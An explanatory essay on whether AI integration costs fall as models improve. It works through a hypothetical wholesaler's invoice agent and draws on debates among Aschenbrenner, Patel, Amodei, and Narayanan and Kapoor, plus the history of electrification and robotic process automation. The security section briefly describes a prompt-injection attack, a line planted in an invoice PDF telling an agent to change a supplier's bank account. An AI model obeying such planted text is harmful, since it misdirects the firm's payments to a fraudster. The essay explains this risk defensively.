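# Whether AI integration costs fall as AI capability rises

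## What integration work consists of

Software integration is the work of making a new program work with the programs, data, rules and people an organisation already has. For AI, this work begins once a company has access to a model, usually by paying a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to use it over the internet. Integration cost is the money and time the company then spends to get the model doing real work in its own systems. Some of this cost is one-time, and some recurs with every piece of work.

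A chatbot that drafts a letter needs almost no integration, because a person moves the text to where it's needed. An agent, meaning an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, needs much more. The amount of integration agents need, and whether better models will reduce it, affects how quickly AI spreads through firms and the economy, a process economists call diffusion. A gain in capability could reach most workplaces within months if better models make integration cheap, but it could otherwise take years, as it did with many earlier technologies.

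An imaginary wholesaler with 150 staff receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month by email. An accounts clerk opens each one, compares it with the order, and types the supplier, amount, tax and account code into the firm's accounting software. Once a week the clerk signs in to the bank's website and sets up the payments, and the finance manager releases them. The firm wants an AI agent to do the clerk's work. The cost of integrating the agent has five parts: access to the software, knowledge of how the organisation works, verification, security and permissions, and approval and liability.

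### Access to the software

The agent has to read the mailbox, write to the accounting program and set up payments at the bank. A staff or contract developer normally builds the connections to these systems. Without them, a clerk can still paste an invoice into a chat window for the model to read, but then has to type the answer into the accounts by hand, so the firm saves very little.

One way to connect an AI model to a program is through the program's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests without using its screen. The maker of the accounting software publishes a list of requests that the program accepts, such as one that creates a bill from a supplier number, an amount and a due date. The developer then writes a connector for that program, which is code that turns the model's output into a request of the right form, sends it, and handles rejected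 requests and timeouts. Such connectors are fast and precise, but somebody has to repair them when the maker changes the API.

Connecting five models to twenty programs takes up to a hundred hand-written connectors, one for each pair. If they all use a shared standard, each model and each program needs code only for its own side of the link, which reduces the total to twenty-five pieces of code. This is the idea behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data.

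If the bank offers the wholesaler neither an API nor a standard connector, the remaining option is a computer-use agent, which operates software as a person does, by reading the display and using a mouse and keyboard. The agent can work on any website the clerk can, so nobody has to write a connector, but it can press the wrong button after a redesign. It usually works inside a logged-in session, the period after a user signs in during which a website accepts requests as that user's, so the bank's website treats the agent's clicks as the clerk's.

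Building a connector probably accounts for less than half of its lifetime cost. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, recalls an old rule of thumb that 60 to 80% of spending on business software comes after initial development, in running, maintaining, extending and retiring it. By that rule, a model that wrote every connector for free would cut only 20 to 40% of the total cost. But the rule is based on books published between 1980 and 2002, and much of maintenance is itself programming, which the same model might take over.

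### What the clerk knows

Much of what the clerk knows isn't in any database. One supplier sends every invoice twice. Freight for the second warehouse goes to a different account code from freight for the first. The firm is in dispute with a packaging company, and the finance manager has verbally told the clerk to hold off paying its bills. The clerk and the manager have to write this down for the agent and keep it up to date. Otherwise, the agent will book freight to the wrong warehouse and pay the packaging company, in entries that look normal.

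In *The Deployment Wall*, an account of why company AI projects stall, Costa (2026) says that assembling clean, well-indexed data with the right permissions is routinely the largest single share of the effort. Costa works for HCLTech, an IT services firm that helps companies with this work, and draws on personal experience and other people's surveys, so the ranking is an informed impression. Costa also counts redesigning jobs and retraining staff as a separate obstacle. For the wholesaler, this belongs under knowledge of the organisation, because someone has to decide what the clerk does once the agent has taken over the typing, and who handles the invoices that the agent cannot.

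### Checking, permissions and signatures

Verification cost is the time and money spent finding out whether the AI's output is right. Here, a clerk compares the agent's entries with invoices, and an auditor later checks a sample. If the agent gets 1% of its entries wrong, it makes 20 errors a month. A better model might reduce that to two, but a clerk who doesn't know which two entries are wrong must still check just as many invoices to find them. If nobody checks, the firm hears about missed payments from unpaid suppliers, but suppliers who were paid twice are less likely to report it.

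Whoever runs the firm's IT handles security and permissions, including which credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a system) the agent holds. The usual rule is least privilege, which means a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The invoice agent might be allowed to read one mailbox and create draft bills, but not to change a supplier's bank details or release a payment. An API key can often be limited in this way, but an agent using the clerk's logged-in session on the bank's website generally has all the clerk's rights.

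Invoices come from outside the firm, so a careless choice here is expensive. In an attack known as prompt injection, a fraudster can plant a line in a PDF that orders a change to a supplier's account number. An agent that treats the line as an instruction may send the next payment to the fraudster. Many companies have not yet dealt with the more basic problem of who is connected to what. Costa cites a finding that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the central login through which a company controls its staff's access to programs. Without it, an administrator can close a departing employee's account and leave the AI connection open.

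Getting approval and settling liability take up the time of people who may never handle an invoice. The finance director has to agree that software may prepare payments, the auditor has to accept the new controls, and someone has to read the bank's terms and the wholesaler's insurance policy to learn who bears the loss if the agent pays the wrong person. This takes few hours of labour but a lot of waiting. If the wholesaler skips it and the agent pays the wrong person, the argument about liability will happen after the money has gone, and the bank and the software vendor will each have good reason to blame the wholesaler.

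A project has to clear every part of the integration work, so the wholesaler earns nothing from even a flawless connector to the bank until the auditor approves. Costa models a company's AI project as six successive stages, from choosing a model to earning a measurable return, with some projects lost at each. If each stage let through 60% of the projects that reached it, independently of the other stages, fewer than 5% would get through all six (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047), however good the model was. The 60% is illustrative, as are Costa's own rates, and real stages are not independent, since a firm with tidy data probably gets its approvals sooner.

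### Capability in numbers, late 2026

Capability means what a model can do when someone gives it the access and information it needs, as tests measure it. A widely followed measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

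$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, and *β* sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It describes how hard a task the agent can manage. METR (2026) has tried to correct the common misreading that it is how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than a person would.

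*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold in a year.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.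 In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Two features of the measure matter more to the wholesaler than its error bars. First, a system that gets half the invoices right is no use to anyone, and METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, which would take many more tasks to measure. Second, the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, because someone at METR has already done the preparation that the clerk and the finance manager would have to do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with little or no context could finish in two hours, and warns that agents do worse on messier work.

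Agents succeed less often in real workplaces than on benchmarks, though their workplace success rates are rising too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on the company's own research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied widely with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Benchmark scores would imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so unclear instructions alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the research group tried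 six leading models on tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. None of these results distinguishes failures caused by a model's lack of ability from those caused by a lack of context or access, and a firm with a disappointing pilot has the same difficulty telling them apart.

### The price of running a model

Capability is also getting cheaper. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Summarizing the report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less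 than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

Made-up but plausible numbers can illustrate the effect on the wholesaler. If an invoice takes as much computing as ten of those exam questions, running the model on 2,000 invoices cost $6,000 a month at the early-2025 price and costs $8 at the later one. If the clerk spends two minutes checking each entry, at $30 an hour, checking costs $2,000 a month in both years. The monthly total has dropped from $8,000 to $2,008, and another 13-fold cut in the price of the model would save the firm about $7 a month.

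The wholesaler would also get less than the full saving described earlier. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out a limit of Epoch AI's report: its calculation assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches the score, and real users don't keep switching. One likely reason is that a careful firm has to repeat its invoice tests after each model upgrade, which replaces the model behind an existing connection with a newer one.

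Neither the price of running a model nor its time horizon is therefore a reliable measure of what it costs to integrate. The question for each of the five parts is whether its cost would fall, stay the same or rise if the same firm used a more capable model for the same task, with the same required accuracy. A lower cost for one part may not bring the start date forward much. If the new model wrote the wholesaler's connectors in an afternoon but the auditor still needed nine months, the agent would not start work for nine months.

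## The arguments for and against AI that integrates itself

People who expect integration costs to collapse compare an AI agent with a new employee. The wholesaler's auditor needs nine months to accept an AI agent, but the wholesaler could hire a second clerk without asking the auditor. The clerk would get a login on the first morning and be entering invoices by the afternoon. They argue that today's agents need connectors, written instructions and special approvals because they are worse than a new employee, and that an AI as good as a new employee would need only what a new employee gets. Opponents reply that the clerk gets the login partly for reasons unrelated to ability.

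### The drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the optimistic argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), when ChatGPT could do little more than answer questions. He listed three things that separated a chatbot from a colleague: it had no information about the firm, it couldn't work on a problem for longer than the equivalent of a few minutes, and it couldn't use a computer as people do, to join calls, send email and open shared documents. He expected developers to fix all three by about 2027. This would produce a drop-in remote worker, an AI to which a company could assign work as it would to a new remote employee, without redesigning the work around it.

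From this he drew a conclusion about timing:

1. Models weaker than a drop-in remote worker need a great deal of tedious work ("schlep") on workflows and infrastructure before a firm profits from them.
2. A drop-in remote worker needs far less, because it fits into the job as it stands.
3. Developers will plausibly finish the drop-in remote worker before firms have finished the tedious work for the weaker models.
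4. So much of the economic value will arrive in a jump, when drop-in remote workers do.

Aschenbrenner called this a "sonic boom", after the noise of a supersonic aircraft, which reaches a listener all at once. He cautiously described the jump as "somewhat discontinuous", and acknowledged elsewhere that regulation or public choice could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

The size of the jump depends on how long it takes to connect today's agents and how soon drop-in remote workers arrive. Suppose the wholesaler needs 24 months to connect today's agent, while a drop-in worker goes on sale after 12 months and needs one month of onboarding. The firm gets no benefit for a year, gets nearly all of it in month 13, and writes off the half-built project. If connecting today's agent took only six months, the firm would start saving money in month six, and the drop-in worker would add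 less. A finance manager who believes Aschenbrenner's forecast also has a good reason to build nothing and wait, which would make the jump bigger.

Falling integration costs alone don't produce Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom", a sudden jump in the gains from AI. If each new model halved the cost of connecting it to old software, firms would adopt AI steadily, starting with the easiest cases, and the gains would arrive over years. A sudden jump requires integration costs to stay high until a model can serve as a drop-in worker, and then collapse.

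### Machines and immigrants

Whether to expect such a threshold depends partly on whether one compares AI with earlier business technologies or with a skilled immigrant. Earlier technologies often took decades to spread because people had to rearrange work around them, whereas a skilled immigrant looks for work that needs doing without waiting for such changes.

Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, argues that economists mistakenly treat advanced AI as capital, when it would in many ways behave more like labour. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responds to those who expect slow integration that highly skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy at once, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do so in the same way. By AGI he means a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running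 companies. He adds that no such system exists, and that a language model trying to run a company for years would "crash and burn".

The comparison between AI and immigrants depends largely on the immigrants being enterprising and well qualified. Plenty are not enterprising, and many well-qualified ones spend years in jobs below their training. A foreign surgeon with twenty years' experience, for example, usually has to requalify before operating. The comparison is strongest for work that needs no licence and whose results a customer can judge.

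The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the same comparison to argue that current models lack human abilities. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) quotes Byrnes's question and calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for what the models can't do. He argues that an AI with human abilities should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Employers also struggle to tell good candidates from bad, whereas a firm could start another copy of a model that had already worked well. Firms still hire people all the time, so he argues that if models were as able as people, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. He put AI developers' revenue at four orders of magnitude below that level.

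Aschenbrenner and Patel both assume that an AI able to do a remote employee's job would spread quickly. Aschenbrenner thinks such an AI is coming soon and therefore predicts a jump in adoption, while Patel concludes that current models are weak because no jump has happened.

According to Patel, models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But nobody has to build a training pipeline for a human assistant each time a laboratory prepares its slides differently. The wholesaler's clerk also learned the freight codes for the two warehouses on the job, probably from a single remark. If Patel is right, a good part of today's integration cost goes to making up for this missing ability, and would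 disappear once models had it.

Revenue is weak evidence for the diagnosis, though. Because revenue is price times quantity and prices are falling so fast, use can grow enormously while revenue grows much less. Revenue would also be small in the early stages of rapid adoption.

### Patel and Amodei

In February 2026 Patel put the argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that some people use "diffusion" as a buzzword to dismiss AI. He expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. He described two steep curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025.

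His best evidence concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer can set it up alone, yet start-ups adopt such a product many months before a large food company does. The large company has to put it through legal, security and compliance reviews and set up access for everyone. Its leaders have to be convinced that spending $50 million makes sense, and then explain to people two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. Many firms find the product so useful that they take shortcuts through their usual purchasing process, so a better product does speed up adoption somewhat.

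This example is more informative than revenue because it holds the model constant. The start-up and the food company can buy the same Claude Code on the same day, so the model alone can't explain a gap of many months. Patel could answer that the food company's work is harder for the model because its code is older and more of its important knowledge isn't written down. A more capable model might then close part of the gap, but the food company would still have to go through legal review.

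Amodei made a concession on capability too, telling Patel that models had not yet mastered operating a computer and that this was holding back deployment. He also described chores that fall between the two explanations. For example, a firm may have an outdated program that checks code before release. The model can rewrite it, but somebody has to notice the problem and tell the model to.

Patel and Amodei disagreed most about knowledge that builds up over months. Patel employs video editors who gradually learn his taste and his audience's, and he asked when a model would be as good as an editor six months into the job. Amodei guessed one to three years. He said such a model would look through the old interviews, the history of edits and the reactions online, and ask the staff questions. Patel suggested that AI had advanced fast in programming because the code serves as a written memory, which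 other jobs mostly lack. Amodei answered that this showed reading could give a model knowledge that takes a newcomer months to acquire.

Much of the knowledge in the wholesaler's accounts department is only in people's heads, so an agent that had read every file in the firm would still pay the disputed packaging bill unless it thought to ask. A good new clerk would ask, and a more capable agent might plausibly do the same. The firm would then not have to write everything down in advance, though the manager would still have to answer the agent's questions.

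Amodei's company, Anthropic, could lose money by misjudging how long revenue will lag behind AI capability. He was at least 90% confident that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, but called his guess of one to three years a hunch, at about 50/50. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead. He said that if it bought $1 trillion worth a year on the assumption of continued tenfold growth, and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, so it buys less. Companies that sell AI have an incentive to exaggerate how fast customers will adopt it, which makes Anthropic's caution about its own spending more persuasive than its forecasts.

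### Present models and future ones

Patel and Amodei agreed that AGI had not arrived, so their argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that firms get too little from present models because the models aren't capable enough. The second is that firms would quickly adopt a future AI that matched a capable employee.

An agent's failure at the wholesaler's invoices supports the claim that present models are not human-level, but it is little evidence of how quickly the firm would adopt an agent that succeeded. Patel also infers that present models are not human-level from their slow adoption, because he expects human-level AI to spread fast. Someone who doubts that expectation can't make this inference and has to examine the models' work directly, as Patel does with the laboratory slides.

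Some definitions of AGI can also unintentionally guarantee that it integrates quickly. A company needs a bank account, contracts and a tax number. If a system counts as AGI in Byrnes's sense only when it can actually run a company, including obtaining these, then AGI integrates quickly by definition, and the open question is when banks and legislators will let such a system exist. If AGI means only the mental abilities of a founder, fast integration is a prediction that could turn out false.

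### Institutions with their own speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the prediction. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, and forecasts that its transformative effects will take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restate their economic argument that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model is progress in the first stage, but the later stages still have their own speed limits. Narayanan used "Adoption happens at human speed" as a slide heading for a World Bank conference.

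For the same reason, they say, people's disappointment with the model GPT-5 in 2025 was not evidence for their view, and a breakthrough would not be evidence against it. They predict slow effects even if capability rises fast.

Their examples vary in strength. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in not modernising, and a more capable model would do little to change that. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest. At the wholesaler, AI would speed up the typing, but the auditor would still hold up the rest of the work.

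ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, are a less clear case. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day nearly a year after OpenAI released them. They take this as proof that having access to a model is different from using it. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. OpenAI had redesigned the product so that users didn't need to learn anything new, which suggests that software can sometimes do the adapting that people would otherwise do slowly.

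The original essay also argues that safety slows adoption. Second Thoughts' review of it, *Lab vs. Life*, relays the case of a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals reason to insist on slow trials. However, the tool only made predictions and couldn't investigate why it was failing, as a competent employee would. The reviewer suggests that defenders of fast adoption might reply that AI may adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to restructure them. They might also reply that firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, may drive out those that follow them.

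Another objection is that slow adoption so far does not show which side is right. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Aschenbrenner similarly forecasts slow and laborious uptake until the drop-in worker arrives, so adoption before then would look much the same whichever side was right.

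Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They also describe the thesis as partly a recommendation, since they think many limits on AI should stay outside the AI. Competition could therefore make their forecast wrong. If firms that drop their safeguards win customers, the limits will weaken even if nobody has refuted the argument for keeping them.

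David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, accepts more of Aschenbrenner's view but thinks much of the economy will adopt drop-in workers more slowly than Aschenbrenner expects. Manheim expects waves of bankruptcies among firms that adapt too late, with some delay while their assets change hands. He doesn't think this would slow AI research, and Aschenbrenner's argument for accelerating progress only requires AI to automate the work of AI researchers. If both are right, AI developers will advance quickly while most workplaces change little.

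AI can also spread without old firms integrating it, if new firms drive them into bankruptcy. A new wholesaler built around agents has no old accounting program to connect and no unwritten rules about freight. If it charges less, it can take an old firm's customers. But it still needs a bank, an insurer and suppliers willing to give it credit.

### What a hired person brings besides ability

Banks and suppliers deal with a new clerk partly because the clerk has a legal identity, which no benchmark measures. The clerk has a passport the bank can check, a name under which the accounting program can record entries, and a binding employment contract. A model doesn't acquire any of these by becoming more capable, so the firm has to issue it credentials and answer for how it uses them.

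Skill doesn't give immigrants permission to work either. In 2016 the United States let foreign science and engineering graduates work there for longer after their studies. Noahpinion's *Roundup 86* quotes a paper by Kwon, Lee and Monras, who found that the change increased the local supply of highly skilled immigrants and led to more new firms. These graduates had the same skills under the old rule, but the new one let them use those skills for longer.

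The clerk can also lose a job, face a lawsuit or go to prison for theft, while an AI has no savings or liberty to lose. This difference matters less for honest mistakes, because the employer usually bears the cost anyway, and no firm recovers a large misdirected payment from a clerk's wages. Personal liability mainly deters fraud and recklessness. A more capable agent may make fewer costly mistakes, which reduces the loss that the firm or its insurer has to cover, but the agent can't cover that loss itself.

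With references, AI has a real advantage, and Patel's point about copies is a strong one. Suppose the wholesaler wants to be 95% sure that an agent gets fewer than one invoice in 1,000 wrong. It has to check about 3,000 invoices in a row without finding an error, since

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

That is six weeks of the firm's invoices. A hundred similar firms using the same model could pool their checks and cover that many invoices in less than a day, whereas every new clerk has to earn trust separately. A more capable model is more likely to pass the checks without an error, but its capability doesn't reduce the number of invoices somebody has to check.

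A pooled record has limits. It doesn't cover details specific to one firm, such as its freight codes, an undetected error appears in every copy at once, and a newer model starts with no record. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a proposal, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped write, to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. In *How Do You Diffuse AI Into the Real World?*, a talk about putting AI into service businesses, Shenoy (2026) advises firms to give a model more autonomy in steps, from assisting a person to working independently for long stretches. Employers treat staff on probation in much the same way, over a period of months.

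Finally, a person's slowness limits the damage from a mistake. The clerk enters about 100 invoices a working day, so a misunderstanding that the manager spots the next morning has spoiled about 100 entries. An agent could enter all 2,000 of the month's invoices before anyone looked. Greater capability may raise the cost of integration here, because a faster agent with wider abilities can do more between checks.

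The firm could hold the agent to a clerk's pace, but it would give up much of what it was paying for. Vernon (2024), in *Integrating AI Agents into Companies*, observes that models with the right context can do a day's work in minutes, but need a different environment from people to make use of this speed. This is a problem for the idea of a drop-in worker, because a firm can give an AI the clerk's job without redesigning anything only if the AI works at roughly the clerk's speed. To gain more, the firm has to rebuild the checks and limits around the job. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, relays suggestions for what to build, including two things a firm wouldn't have to pay for if it hired a person: tools that condense agents' behaviour into signals an expert can follow, and systems that fail gently when machine activity outruns anyone's ability to measure it.

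## What earlier technologies cost to integrate

A factory owner who bought an electric motor in the 1890s could put it where the steam engine had stood and change nothing else, which was quick but saved little, or rebuild the factory around electricity. Most of the benefit came from rebuilding, which took American manufacturers about 40 years. A firm that gives an AI agent a clerk's job has much the same choice.

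### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces factories' switch from steam to electric power through the reports of engineers who worked on it. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept every shaft and belt. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that one department could run while the others stood idle. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of production, so total costs fell by less than 1%.

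The large gains came from unit drive, a separate motor for every machine. With no shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and build lighter roofs. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. The reports came from enthusiasts describing their own factories, so the average gain was probably smaller.

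To adopt unit drive, owners needed new layouts and often new buildings, as well as five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend.

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard comparison for the slow gains from computers. According to David (1990), electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine puts it at 78% in 1929. Productivity also rose late. David and Wright (2003) calculate in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into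 it for some three decades, then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929.

This 40-year delay had both technical and organisational causes, but it's hard to tell how many years a better motor would have saved, because several changes came close together. Owners didn't want to scrap steam-age plants that still worked, and a better motor would have done little to change that. But cheap power from utilities became widely available only after about 1914, and for years the cheapest and simplest motors couldn't vary their speed efficiently. After mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial labour also cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier, which gave owners another reason to rebuild.

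Countries that electrified later did it faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and David and Wright find that its factories had roughly caught up with American ones by the end of the decade. Japanese factories were more completely electrified than American ones by 1930, partly because many small workshops went straight from hand tools to electric machines. This suggests that much of the American delay came from working out designs that others could then copy and from waiting for old plants to wear out. A new wholesaler with no old accounting program is in a similar position to the Japanese workshops.

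Suppliers can also take on some of the work. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free, because it wanted to sell them electricity.

Replacing a factory's steam engine with one big electric motor was a drop-in change, and it brought the smallest gain. This suggests that using AI as a drop-in worker may also bring limited gains. The history is weaker evidence about how long AI will take to integrate, because a model, unlike a motor, can help with the redesign, at least by drafting a new procedure and writing the code for it.

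### Spending that the accounts leave out

Computers also needed a lot of work around them. Computerworld reports a breakdown by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of the average costs in a $20.5 million software project. The parts add up to slightly more than the stated total:

| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.8 million | 4% |
| Software | $3.2 million | 15% |
| Implementation (pilots, redesign of processes, consultants) | $9.3 million | 45% |
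| Deployment (labour, travel, training) | $7.5 million | 36% |

The company spent more than five dollars on implementation and deployment for every dollar it spent on software. If the software had been free, the project would still have cost 85% as much. A capable model might also reduce the implementation bill, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the consultants were writing code or persuading departments to change how they worked. The cost breakdown doesn't separate the two.

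A company's balance sheet shows the computers but usually not the retrained staff or the new procedures. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how this distorts productivity statistics. While employees are redesigning the ordering process, they produce fewer goods for sale, so the firm appears to be getting less out of the same labour and capital. Once the new process works, output rises without any visible increase in what goes in, and the firm appears to have become more productive than it really has. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, like a letter J. For one type of investment, such as software, it is

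$$g^{*}-g=\left(\frac{\lambda}{z}-1\right)\frac{zI}{Y}\,(g_I-g_K)$$

Here *g* is measured productivity growth and *g*\* is true growth. The ratio *λ/z* is the value of everything the firm builds with a dollar of software, including the software itself. *zI/Y* is software spending as a share of output, *g<sub>I</sub>* is the growth of that spending, and *g<sub>K</sub>* is the growth of the capital stock. Suppose *λ/z* is 5, firms spend 2% of output on software, and that spending grows 10% a year while capital grows 4%. Measured growth is then about half a percentage point a year below true growth (4 × 0.02 × 0.06). If spending growth later falls to 1%, measured growth is about a quarter of a point above true growth.

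Economists can't observe the ratio directly, so they infer it from stock prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that each dollar of computer capital goes with about $12 of a firm's market value, with a standard error of $4. If investors price firms correctly, the other $11 is the value of trained people, new processes and other assets missing from the accounts. But well-run firms may both buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons, which would inflate the figure. And the estimate measures these assets' value to investors, which may differ from what the firm paid to create them.

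The hidden spending also seems to vary widely between countries. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, software-related investment led the statistics to understate productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points. The effect was much smaller in Britain and Germany, and the method detected none in France or Japan. The data are rough because the researchers estimated each firm's software from its total assets and an industry average.

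Bounfour and colleagues think European and Japanese firms use software that American firms paid to develop, and are more reluctant than American firms to reorganise. They also suggest that Japanese firms may need less training because they buy more customised software. If so, firms can choose whether to spend money on training staff to use the software or on customising the software to suit staff, and AI that writes code cheaply would make customisation more attractive.

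### Scripts that click through screens

Robotic process automation (RPA) was meant to avoid much of this cost. RPA programs, which companies such as UiPath and Blue Prism sold widely in the 2010s, run scripts that click and type in other software. This makes them the closest forerunner of computer-use agents, though a person has to specify each step in advance.

Vendors sold RPA as a way to automate work without changing existing systems. A bank whose decades-old program had no API could have a script sign in through the same screens as the staff and copy figures into a newer system, without waiting for the IT department to build a connection. This often worked well for stable, repetitive tasks, and it was much quicker than replacing the old program.

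The cost came back as maintenance, because software updates could break the scripts. A script finds a button by a stored description, such as the button's internal name or position on the display. After an update renames the button or adds a pop-up window, the description may match nothing, and the script stops. If it matches the wrong thing, the script may type an amount into the wrong box and carry on.

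Suppose the wholesaler's payment script depends on 30 such descriptions, and each has a 1% chance of going out of date in any month. The chance that all 30 still work at the end of the month is

$$0.99^{30}\approx 0.74$$

so the script breaks about one month in four. A firm with 20 scripts like this would have about five to repair every month. Firms that relied on RPA needed people to monitor the scripts, retest them before software updates and deal with the cases they didn't cover. Before any of this, someone had to write down the task click by click, including the exceptions that the clerk handled from memory.

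More capable AI should reduce the repair work. A model that can recognise the payment button after a redesign doesn't need a stored description of it, and it may also be able to close a pop-up. But checking may become harder. A script does the same thing every time until the screen changes, while an agent may choose different clicks on each run, so past tests on the same screen are a less reliable guide to what the agent will do next.

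### Five bakers and a computer-vision system

RPA was cheap to start and expensive to maintain. Computer vision, software that interprets images, had a large cost at the start, because engineers had to adapt each system to its task. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked which tasks were worth that expense. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the team, gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of food. A system that took over the checking would save

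$$5\times \$48{,}000\times 0.06=\$14{,}400\text{ a year}$$

That is far less than a customised system would cost. If the system cost a hypothetical $200,000 a year, a bakery would need about 70 bakers to break even. The researchers call this size the minimum viable scale.

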